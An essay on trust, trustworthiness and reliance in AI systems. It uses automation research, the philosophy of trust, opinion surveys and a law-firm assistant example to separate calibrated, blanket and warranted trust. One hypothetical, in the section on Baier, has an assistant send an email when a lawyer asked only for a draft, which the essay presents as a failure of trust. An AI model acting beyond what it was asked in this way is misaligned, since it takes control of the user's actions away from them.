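# Calibrated and Blanket Trust in AI Systems, and How Deployers Can Earn the Calibrated Kind

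## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) regularly act on outputs that they have not checked and sometimes could not check. Whether they are right to do so depends on the system, the task and what they know about both. Two bodies of research address this question. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists studying automation in cockpits, factories and ships have asked why operators rely on a machine that is failing or refuse to use one that works. Philosophers of trust first studied relations between people and turned to machines much later. Both fields use the words trust, trustworthiness and reliance. The three words have different meanings, though people use them almost interchangeably in ordinary speech.

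Trust is an attitude: a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system or organisation does, because they expect it to do what it should. This definition is adapted from a 1995 one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See describe as the most widely accepted in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Vulnerability is central to it, since someone who stands to lose nothing from a failure has no need to trust. Lee and See would strictly call a willingness an intention, because in their account beliefs lead to attitudes, then to intentions, then to behaviour. For most purposes that distinction matters little. The difference between attitude and behaviour matters more, because workload, lack of time or an operator's self-confidence can stop people from acting in line with their trust.

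Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in describing it as acting on the supposition that a person, artefact or natural process will do a certain thing. For example, a sailor may rely on the tide to peak at half past eight. The supposition need not be a belief, and people can rely on something without noticing.

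Trustworthiness is the actual capacity of a system or organisation to do what people might trust it to do, whether or not anyone trusts it. A bridge with a cracked beam is untrustworthy even if the whole town drives over it without worrying.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 essay from which most later philosophy of trust starts, Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, perhaps counting on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, but they no longer trust it. Lee and See describe the reverse, where operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard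 Madoff, trusting someone who was not trustworthy. Lee and See also cite a case from the 1980s in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, and so did not benefit from whatever trustworthiness the controllers had.

### A law firm and its assistant

Suppose a law firm gives its lawyers one AI assistant to draft emails, summarise documents and find case citations (references to earlier court decisions that support a legal argument). The outside company that built the underlying model is the developer, the firm that provides the assistant is the deployer, and the lawyers who act on its output are the users. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company offers its own chatbot to the public.

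Errors in some of the three jobs are easier to catch than in others. A lawyer reads a draft email before sending it and will usually catch a wrong date. Someone who has not read the document cannot tell what a summary has left out. A citation can look perfect but refer to a case that does not exist or that decided something else. Looking it up takes a few minutes, but if nobody does, the error goes before a judge.

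Trusting the assistant is also different from trusting the company that made it. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the example of an old climbing rope. Even if the manufacturer had every good intention, the climber still has to decide whether to trust this particular rope after its history of use and abuse. Likewise, the firm can believe that the developer is honest and competent but still doubt the assistant's citations. It can also find the assistant's summaries excellent but hesitate to send the developer its clients' confidential papers.

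Baier treats trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and notes that B can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions. An assistant that sent an email when a lawyer had asked only for a draft would fail in the same way, even if the email was good.

### Misuse and disuse

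Automation researchers had names for these failures well before language models existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped.

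False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, an alarm that catches nearly every fault but also sounds in 5 per cent of healthy cases will sound about fifty-one times per thousand checks. About fifty of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly in most cases, but will miss the real fault.

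In this scheme, designers and managers commit abuse when they automate whatever they can without regard for how people will perform afterwards, and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. Parasuraman and Riley add that this can encourage both misuse and disuse.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of misuse. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The following night it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

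About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning (NTSB, 1997). It then estimated the position from heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second, then showed SOL and DR on a screen three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read this mark. For more than thirty hours, the autopilot steered by increasingly inaccurate positions while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

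Most of the safeguards on the bridge depended on the GPS they were supposed to check. One alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS switched to dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same heading and speed data, so they agreed. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on the chart by hand, but they used coordinates from the GPS. A lawyer who asks the assistant whether its own citations are genuine is making much the same check. A separate Loran-C receiver, which uses radio signals from stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two of the officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

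The officers also failed to seek or act on evidence from outside the instruments. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he took no action.

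The officers had reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB thought that they may have concluded from this record that a second source was unnecessary. They kept their confidence in the equipment after it had changed. The board put the officers' overreliance first among the probable causes. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act. Much of that list concerns the people who built and installed the system, and comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

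### The dispute over trusting machines

Lee and See describe people as trusting automation. Many philosophers think this is a mistake because, in their view, people can only rely on machines.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from Baier. On Baier's account, trusting people means depending on their good will, and so accepting vulnerability to possible but unexpected ill will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. Had Kant slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they depended on his habits and not on his good will. A navigation receiver or a language model seems to be like Kant's habits, in that it can disappoint the people who depend on it but cannot betray them.

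Good will is a weak basis for explaining even trust between people. Nguyen reports O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor purely for the doctor's professionalism. Ferrario cites the philosopher Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's good will but hardly trusts the victim. Later philosophers have therefore explained trust in other ways. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it.

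*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan is arguing against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. On what Ryan calls the affective account, the trusted party must act from good will and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. On the normative account, it must be answerable for what it ought to do. Present systems satisfy neither account, because they do not care about anyone and nobody can sensibly hold them responsible. The rational account treats trust as a prediction that the other party will perform. AI can satisfy this account, since people can have confidence in it, judge it competent and be vulnerable to it, but Ryan says this is only reliance. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer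 who treats the women on his staff properly for fear of legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but they do not trust him.

The example is good, but it may prove less than Ryan needs. It shows that motives matter to trust when the trusted party has them. The dispute is over whether we can trust something that has no motives, and an example about an employer will not persuade someone who thinks a climber can trust a rope.

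Nguyen holds that, besides trust in people, there is a kind of trust that consists in no longer questioning whether a thing will do its job. People trust firm ground in this way when they cross it thinking about other things. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests each step, and doesn't trust the ground even after putting their weight on it. This trust is a general disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives a moment's doubt. When firm ground gives way, people feel something sharper than disappointment, and Nguyen quotes accounts of earthquakes and war in which the writers describe no longer trusting the ground. Nguyen's explanation is that people have limited attention and so have to build outside things into their own thinking and acting, which makes the failure of such a thing rather like the failure of one's memory or hands.

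One can reply that betrayal by the ground is a figure of speech. Nguyen finds the expression perfectly natural, but grants that simple objects are not open to moral criticism. Nguyen cares more about the attitude than about the word.

Ferrario tries to avoid the dispute by starting from reliance, which everyone agrees is possible with machines. Trust then becomes a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree. It is high when a person puts little effort into monitoring the system or is very confident that it will perform. Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts its correct readings and rejects its wrong ones, but to do so he studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but contains less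 trust. If the hospital requires everyone to make certain checks, Bob's trust can still rise as his confidence does. The amount of checking alone therefore does not show how much a person trusts a system, and a law firm with a compulsory citation check cannot use that check to judge how much its lawyers trust their AI system.

On this view, all reliance involves some trust, so Baier's shoppers would trust the shop a little, which differs markedly from ordinary usage. Ferrario also concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically. The older definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable applies to machines with fewer drawbacks. It requires a person with something at stake and an expectation, but does not require the other party to have a will.

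For the law firm, a good deal of this disagreement is about wording. The share of the assistant's citations that refer to real cases is the same whether the lawyers trust it or merely rely on it. But Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets the people who build and deploy it disown what it does, and that worry seems right whichever theory of trust one holds. If a false citation reaches a court, the assistant cannot answer for it. A deployer that asks its clients for trust is asking them to trust the deployer itself. They need a reason to think that the assistant performs well, and another to think that the firm would tell them if it did not. Test scores can provide the first reason but are little evidence of the firm's honesty.

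Nguyen's account also draws attention to the deployer's control over when users stop asking questions. Nguyen observes that the way Google Search works can change without its users knowing, and that people who have stopped questioning a tool are exposed to every such change. A developer can replace the model behind the firm's assistant in the same way. Lawyers who satisfied themselves about the assistant in March would then be relying on a different system in June without having changed their opinion of it.

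### Well-placed trust

Onora O'Neill, the philosopher who used the Madoff example, has called more trust a "stupid aim", though an organisation in the firm's position may be tempted by it. *How to trust intelligently* (O'Neill, 2013) argues that sensible people want to place trust and mistrust where each is deserved. Trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. People can easily overlook the restriction to particular matters. A lawyer may have found the assistant dependable for emails but never looked up one of its citations, so the question "Do you trust the assistant?" is incomplete without a specific task. Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can do on the task at hand.

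Deployers can't obtain trust directly because, as O'Neill put it in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, trust is for the other party to give or withhold. They can work on their own trustworthiness and on the evidence for it. Campaigns to raise confidence may well succeed, but misplaced trust has no value to the people who place it, however useful it is to those who want to deceive them. Usage figures don't show whether trust is well placed. A firm that counts how many lawyers open the assistant each day is measuring reliance, and the count could rise even if the lawyers were relying on the assistant as uncritically as the Royal Majesty's crew relied on automated navigation.

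Evidence will not remove the need for trust entirely. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill points out that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that some of that trust will therefore be misplaced. Trust is unnecessary where there is proof, so a lawyer who has looked up a citation and read the case no longer has to trust the assistant about it. The assistant's summaries are harder to check, because the only complete check is to read the whole document, and a firm whose lawyers did that every time would have little reason to ask for summaries.

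## Calibrated trust and blanket trust

If the law firm asked its lawyers to rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 100, the average might be 85. That could be about right for draft emails and far too high for citations, but the firm could not tell from the average. Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust fits a system: calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

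Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal are overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it are distrust, which may lead to disuse. The axes need a common scale, and the easiest one is a success rate. If a lawyer expects nine in ten summaries to be sound, and nine in ten are, the lawyer's trust is calibrated.

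Resolution is how much trust varies with capability. Suppose the assistant gets 99 per cent of emails right, 90 per cent of summaries and 70 per cent of citations, and a lawyer estimates 90, 88 and 86 per cent. The lawyer has ranked the tasks correctly, but the resolution of their trust is poor because their estimates span only 4 points while the assistant's accuracy spans 29.

Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust or doubt particular functions of a system rather than having one opinion of the whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change in the situation, rather than only long-term changes. The Royal Majesty's officers showed low temporal specificity when they went on trusting their GPS receiver after it had failed.

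A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The lawyer with three separate figures has some functional specificity but poor resolution. A colleague who finds three false citations and cuts their rating of the whole assistant from 90 to 60 has responded strongly to evidence, but has also lowered their trust in its emails, which are as good as before.

Blanket trust is trust with poor resolution and poor specificity. It applies one level of trust to every task and doesn't change when the system or the evidence does. That level can be high or low. A lawyer who files the assistant's citations without reading them ignores the differences between tasks, and so does a lawyer who won't use it even for emails because it once invented a case. Blanket trust can even fall on Lee and See's diagonal, if its single level equals the system's average performance. Trust therefore needs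 resolution and specificity, as well as a correct average, to match the system's performance on a particular task.

A trusting temperament differs from blanket trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on people monitoring automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. If so, a deployer worried about blanket trust would gain little by choosing its most suspicious staff to use the system.

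### Right on average

Suppose an assistant answers 800 routine questions and 200 hard ones. It gets 780 of the routine questions right (97.5 per cent) and 120 of the hard ones (60 per cent), so its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. A user who trusts it at 90 per cent on every question is calibrated on average, but their trust is 7.5 points too low on routine questions and 30 points too high on hard ones. The two errors cancel because there are four times as many routine questions.

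Now suppose that the user, working alone, gets 80 per cent of both kinds right.

| What the user does | Routine questions right (of 800) | Hard questions right (of 200) | Total right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Always follows it | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Follows it only on routine questions | 780 | 160 | 940 |

The user with blanket trust at 90 per cent will always follow the assistant, because 90 is more than 80. That is sensible given what they believe, and it gives 900 right answers. A user who knows where the assistant is weak gets 940, which is two-fifths fewer errors with no improvement in the assistant. Blanket distrust does worst with these numbers, at 800.

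The gain depends on the user's ability to tell hard questions from routine ones. Each hard question the user takes back adds 0.2 right answers on average, and each routine question taken back by mistake loses slightly less than that, but there are far more routine questions. A user who spots every hard question but also takes back two in seven of the routine ones ends up with 900 right answers again, the same as from following the assistant throughout. A warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" is therefore of little use here, since it applies equally to all 1,000 questions.

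It also depends on the user's own abilities. A junior lawyer might also be right 80 per cent of the time overall, but get 700 of the routine questions right and only 100 of the hard ones. The assistant is right on 60 per cent of the hard questions and the junior on only 50, so if the junior answered those alone, the total would fall from 900 to 880. The junior does better to rely on the assistant for both kinds of question, while trusting it much less on the hard ones and perhaps asking a senior colleague about those.

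An update can change how accurate a system is on different kinds of questions without changing its overall accuracy. If a new version gets 99 per cent of routine questions right and 54 per cent of hard ones, it is still right 900 times in 1,000, and the developer could truthfully advertise the same accuracy as before. A lawyer who brings it mostly hard questions would be getting worse answers, and to notice this would need trust with some temporal specificity, meaning trust that responds to changes in the system over time.

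### Calibrated people and calibrated models

Engineers also call a model calibrated, but in a different sense. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers scored at 70 per cent are right. Engineers can test this without users, from a list of scores and a list of correct answers.

Calibrated trust is a property of the person using the assistant. A law librarian who has looked up hundreds of the assistant's citations may know very well which kinds to doubt, even if the assistant displays no confidence scores. Lawyers who see accurate scores may ignore them, or read 70 per cent as "probably fine" and file the document. Whether displaying scores improves people's decisions has to be tested in experiments.

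Average calibration is a weak property in a model, just as it is in a person. If the assistant in the example gave each of its 1,000 answers a score of 90 per cent, its scores would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help anyone find the hard questions. Scores of 97.5 per cent on routine questions and 60 per cent on hard ones would be equally well calibrated and far more useful.

### What surveys of general trust measure

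Most published figures on trust in AI come from surveys that ask large numbers of people broad questions. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that the question "Do people trust AI?" has to become "Trust which AI to do what?" They also find that the usual questionnaires combine questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable and whether it has integrity. Two people could get the same total score, one because they think a system is accurate and the other because they think its makers mean well.

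Everett and colleagues illustrate the point with one of the largest surveys of trust in AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI. Overall, 46 per cent were at least somewhat willing. The figure was 52 per cent for AI in healthcare, 45 for AI in general, 44 for generative AI and 42 for AI in human resources.

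Gillespie and colleagues reasonably take these differences as a sign that trust depends on context, but the differences are small. Only ten points separate healthcare from human resources, while 54 points separate Nigeria (79 per cent) from Finland (25 per cent). A good part of what the question measures therefore seems to be a general attitude that varies from country to country. National averages cannot show how much any one person's trust varies between tasks, and "healthcare AI" is not really one task, since it could mean reading a scan or booking an appointment. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that the higher figure for healthcare may partly reflect people's trust in doctors, in which case some respondents were rating the deployer.

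The same survey measured people's willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. It also measured their opinions of AI systems. 65 per cent agreed that the systems have the technical ability to give accurate and helpful output, and 52 per cent agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. Everett and colleagues make a similar distinction between performance trust and moral trust. They cite a preprint covering 20 systems, in which performance was the better indicator of overall trust for Google Maps and morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones.

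People's answers vary more when they are asked about specific tasks. For its *AI Monitor*, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026, and asked how comfortable they were with AI doing most of the work on various tasks. On average, 71 per cent were comfortable with it for online search results, 48 per cent for news stories, 47 per cent for screening job applicants and 38 per cent for political advertisements with realistic generated video. Respondents distinguished between tasks, but their comfort doesn't measure how competent they think AI is. For example, someone may object to AI making political advertisements because they expect it to make them well.

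People can report low trust in AI and still use it carelessly. In the Ipsos survey, 63 per cent agreed with the statement "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", and 31 per cent with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". The second group is closer to blanket trust, though even they may have been thinking only of the few tasks they use the tools for. Gillespie and colleagues found that about two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, while 46 per cent of the public were willing to trust AI. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

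Pollsters have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly identical answers. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans how often they could trust information generated by AI, 51 per cent said only some of the time and 24 per cent said hardly ever. A computer scientist at the university called this reassuring. A year later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 49 and 27 per cent for the same answers, and found that 51 per cent of people used AI to research topics that interested them. One of his colleagues wrote that the "contradiction between use and trust of AI is striking".

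There need not be a contradiction. A well-calibrated user of the assistant in the worked example might reply "only some of the time" if they mostly asked it hard questions, but so might someone who had a vague unease about AI and no idea when it fails. The 2026 poll also found that 81 per cent of people would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI were proven more accurate. Quinnipiac's experts read this as lack of trust. But in the worked example, the assistant is more accurate than its user, and the two together are still more accurate than either alone when the user knows which questions to answer themselves.

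One question in a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 American adults comes closer to measuring blanket trust. Ten per cent said that there was no task they wouldn't trust AI with, so most people evidently don't trust it with everything. Opinion polls don't measure how AI systems perform, so they can't show whether people distrust AI with the right tasks.

Researchers who study calibration have to establish how capable a system is as well as how much people trust it. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, requiring each experiment to specify the system's capability and compare people's trust with it. They left out studies that showed only that an explanation had raised trust, because nobody could tell whether the increase was appropriate. This rule would also exclude every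 survey described above. A limitation of the 96 papers is that none reports a field study.

Irlenbusch (2026) reviews experimental economics in *Human Trust in AI* and concludes that people's reliance on algorithms varies with the context, rather than being uniformly distrustful or deferential. He adds that some resistance to AI is principled. A person who thinks a human should decide on parole may reject an algorithm they believe is accurate, and it would be a mistake to record this as distrust that needs correcting.

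### Decisions without a known right answer

In the worked example, every question had a right answer that someone knew. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many of the decisions for which people now consult AI have no known right answer, and that researchers have applied the idea of calibration well beyond the settings it was made for.

They start from decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the possible outcomes. They may also know the odds, as in a lottery, or be able to learn them from more information. In a large-world problem, people do not know all the possible outcomes, cannot find them out, and may be unsure what they want. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to found the theory of maximising expected utility, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory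 to large-world problems.

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The path was shorter, so the hiker's trust in the tool's answer was well placed. But the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience, and these options never came up in the exchange with the tool.

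From cases like this they derive three things that calibration presupposes:

1. Somebody can establish whether the system's output was correct. Otherwise there is no actual trustworthiness for trust to match. A surveyor can measure a path, but no one can look up which path will spare the hiker an injury.
2. The benchmark is stable. If the system changes what its users believe or want, it shifts the standard by which they will judge its advice.
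3. The decision frame is fixed, meaning that the options, the goals and the possible consequences are already settled. The only question left is whether to accept the recommendation.

They conclude that calibration is misapplied when these conditions fail, and add that experimenters often hide the failure by turning a large-world problem into a small-world one they can score.

Citation checking meets the conditions fairly well. Court records show whether a case exists, and experienced lawyers will usually agree on whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The firm can estimate how often the assistant is right by checking a sample of citations. The benchmark can change, as when a higher court overturns a case, but the assistant doesn't cause that. The frame is also fixed as long as the question is whether a case supports a sentence, but not once a lawyer asks whether to make the argument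 at all.

Trust is much harder to calibrate for career advice. Suppose one of the lawyers asks the assistant whether to leave the firm for a government post. If she leaves and is happy, that does not show the advice was correct, because nobody can observe the years she would have spent at the firm. Researchers could perhaps compare many people who received such advice with many who did not, and ask all of them five years later how satisfied they were. But that would make satisfaction the standard, and she may be trying to decide whether to put satisfaction ahead of income or public service. The conversation may also change what she values. If the assistant dwells on prestige, she may come to care more about prestige and then judge the advice excellent. She may also be asking the wrong question, if she needs a different department or three months off.

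Benk and Sokol argue that formalising such decisions better would not meet the objection. Their example is a framework by Guo and colleagues that measures reliance with statistical decision theory. An analyst who states what each outcome is worth to the person and how a rational person would use the available information can calculate the best achievable result and how far short people fall. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled, because it assumes known values, rational updating and an optimal benchmark. These are the small-world assumptions that they set out to question.

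This answer seems right for the lawyer's question. Someone could assign numbers to her goals and compute the best choice, but choosing the numbers would be most of the decision. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help at that stage, by working out with people what their goals and alternatives are, and whether they should delegate the choice at all. They concede that this kind of success is hard to judge, since few people would call the hiker's decision good after the head injury, however sound the reasoning was.

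The objection is weaker against calibrated trust than the paper's title might suggest. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and large decisions usually include several of those. The lawyer will want to know what the government post pays, how much notice she must give and whether her pension can move with her. She can check the answers to these questions and match her trust in the assistant to its record on them. The danger is that she finds it right about the pension and then trusts it just as much on whether to take the post.

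## Warranted trust: when trust has the right cause

Two lawyers at the firm might each correctly expect 70 per cent of the assistant's citations to be right, one after looking up a hundred of them and the other by guessing. Both have calibrated trust, but only the lawyer who checks is likely to notice if the assistant gets worse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference by what causes a person's trust. On this account, trust requires a risk, is always trust that the system will uphold some contract, and is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

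### Risk and contracts

Trust is in question only when people see a risk in using a system, meaning they believe a bad outcome is possible but not certain. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses credit scores from an AI system, does not want borrowers to default, and knows that a score could be wrong. A researcher therefore learns little by asking people whether they trust a system if those people already know the right answer. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of seven language datasets common in research on interpretable AI involved enough effort and high enough stakes for trust to be a meaningful question.

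A contract is what a person trusts a system to do in a given context, whether stated or implied. Tim Miller's *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) gives the example of an air traffic control system that may have to calculate possible collisions correctly and within a set time. The law firm's lawyers may trust their assistant to cite cases that exist, to cite cases that support the argument, and to keep clients' papers confidential. These are three separate contracts, and the assistant could keep any one of them while breaking the others. Users may also assume a contract that the developer never meant to uphold, so Jacovi and colleagues ask developers to state which contracts their models maintain.

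Suppose a model that rates loan applicants does no better overall than a coin toss, but an explanation reveals that it is usually right about salaried applicants. A loan officer now has good reason to trust it about those applicants. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar case that trusting a model to keep a contract to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

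### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses a broader definition for AI agents that serve as sources of knowledge, based on competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. The two definitions may differ less than they seem to, since a firm that wants an honest assistant can make honesty one of the contracts.

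Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a contract warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. That means someone could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good-looking interface, so the two tend to go together, and a user who trusts a model because of its interface may often be right. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before. The researchers cite a real case from work by Ghassemi and colleagues, in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

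The definition suggests a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

If trust does not change, it has some other cause. Miller argues that studies of explanations need this kind of manipulation, because an explanation that raises trust in a bad model does harm. In one design he describes, from Huber and colleagues, participants gain experience with two agents that differ in quality, without knowing which is better. They must then choose an agent for each new task without seeing its answer. The firm could try something similar by giving some of its lawyers a deliberately weakened assistant. It would have to use closed cases, since the weakened version would produce more false citations.

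### Right by luck

Suppose 70 per cent of the assistant's citations are right, and an update lowers this to 50 per cent. Four lawyers who trust it for different reasons would respond differently.

| Lawyer | Why they trust the citations | Share they expect to be right before the update (truth: 70%) | Share they expect after it (truth: 50%) | Calibrated before the update? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
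| Ann | Looks up a random sample every month | 70% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Likes the interface, and guesses | 70% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Carol | Checks only that the cited cases exist | 85% | 65% | No | Yes |
| Dan | Assumes that expensive software works | 95% | 95% | No | No |

Ben is right only by luck, but before the update, comparing his trust with the assistant's accuracy would not distinguish him from Ann. Carol is wrong throughout, because she never finds out that 15 per cent of the citations refer to real cases that decided something else. But her trust falls when the assistant starts inventing more cases, so the firm could correct it by teaching her to read the cases as well. Correcting Ben's figure would achieve little, because it would be out of date after the next update.

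Jacovi and colleagues nearly equate warranted and calibrated trust. They write that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", and they compare trust becoming warranted with calibration in Lee and See's sense. Yet their definition allows for a case like Ben's, since they note that a trustworthy model can attract unwarranted trust, which it will not betray. Miller has the same difficulty. He writes that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, not if the two merely coincide, but his two-by-two table counts all trust in a trustworthy system as warranted.

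*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust. Trust is appropriate, in the review's terms, when it equals the system's actual trustworthiness, and warranted when that trustworthiness causes it, so appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, if a shopper trusts an online shop because its website looks good, this trust is appropriate only if the shop happens to deserve it. One of the 65 papers reviewed instead defined warranted trust as a match between a system's real capabilities and those its user perceives, which would include Ben. The review keeps the word "calibrated" for trust that people have corrected over repeated use.

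### Where warrant comes from

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what the user already thinks good reasoning looks like. For example, a patient may trust a doctor more for citing respectable studies, even without understanding the studies in detail. Someone who has no idea which questions matter can't gain intrinsic trust in a small decision tree, even though its short series of yes-or-no questions is easy to follow.

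The firm's assistant can earn intrinsic trust by explaining its citations only if the explanations reflect how it chose the cases. Lawyers know what a good legal argument looks like, but they learn nothing about the assistant's reasoning from a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose a case. Such an explanation can still be useful if it quotes a passage that the lawyer can look up, though this checks only the answer.

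Extrinsic trust comes from how a system behaves. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from a school with rigorous exams. They list three ways to get it:

- **Expert proxies.** A specialist examines the system and users rely on the specialist's opinion.
- **Deployment data.** Someone looks at how the system performs in real use, where the cases are realistic but nobody controls them and the right answers may be unknown.
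- **Test sets.** Someone runs the system on examples with known answers. These may differ from real use, but the tester can choose them to examine a particular contract, such as equal treatment of people of different races.

They add that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A test score shows a user only how well the system answered other people's questions, so the user needs a reason to think it will do as well on their own. A good score provides that reason when only a system capable of keeping the contract could have achieved it. This depends on three assumptions about the data, each of which could fail for the firm.

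The test data must represent what the test is supposed to measure, with correct answers and a realistic mix of cases. Suppose the assistant gets 95 per cent of citations right on well-known points of law and 45 per cent on obscure ones. It will score 90 per cent on a test with nine well-known points for every obscure one. A firm whose questions divide evenly between the two will get 70 per cent, even though the test score was reported accurately.

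Conditions must also have stayed much the same since the test. A new statute can make last year's correct citation wrong, or the firm can take on a new kind of work.

Finally, the measure must match the contract, so that a system passes if and only if it can keep the contract. Counting a citation as correct whenever the case exists would repeat Carol's mistake on a larger scale. Some contracts have no single adequate measure. Jacovi and colleagues mention fairness, for which researchers have several formal definitions. Each captures a different aspect, and no system can satisfy them all.

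### How sensitive trust must be

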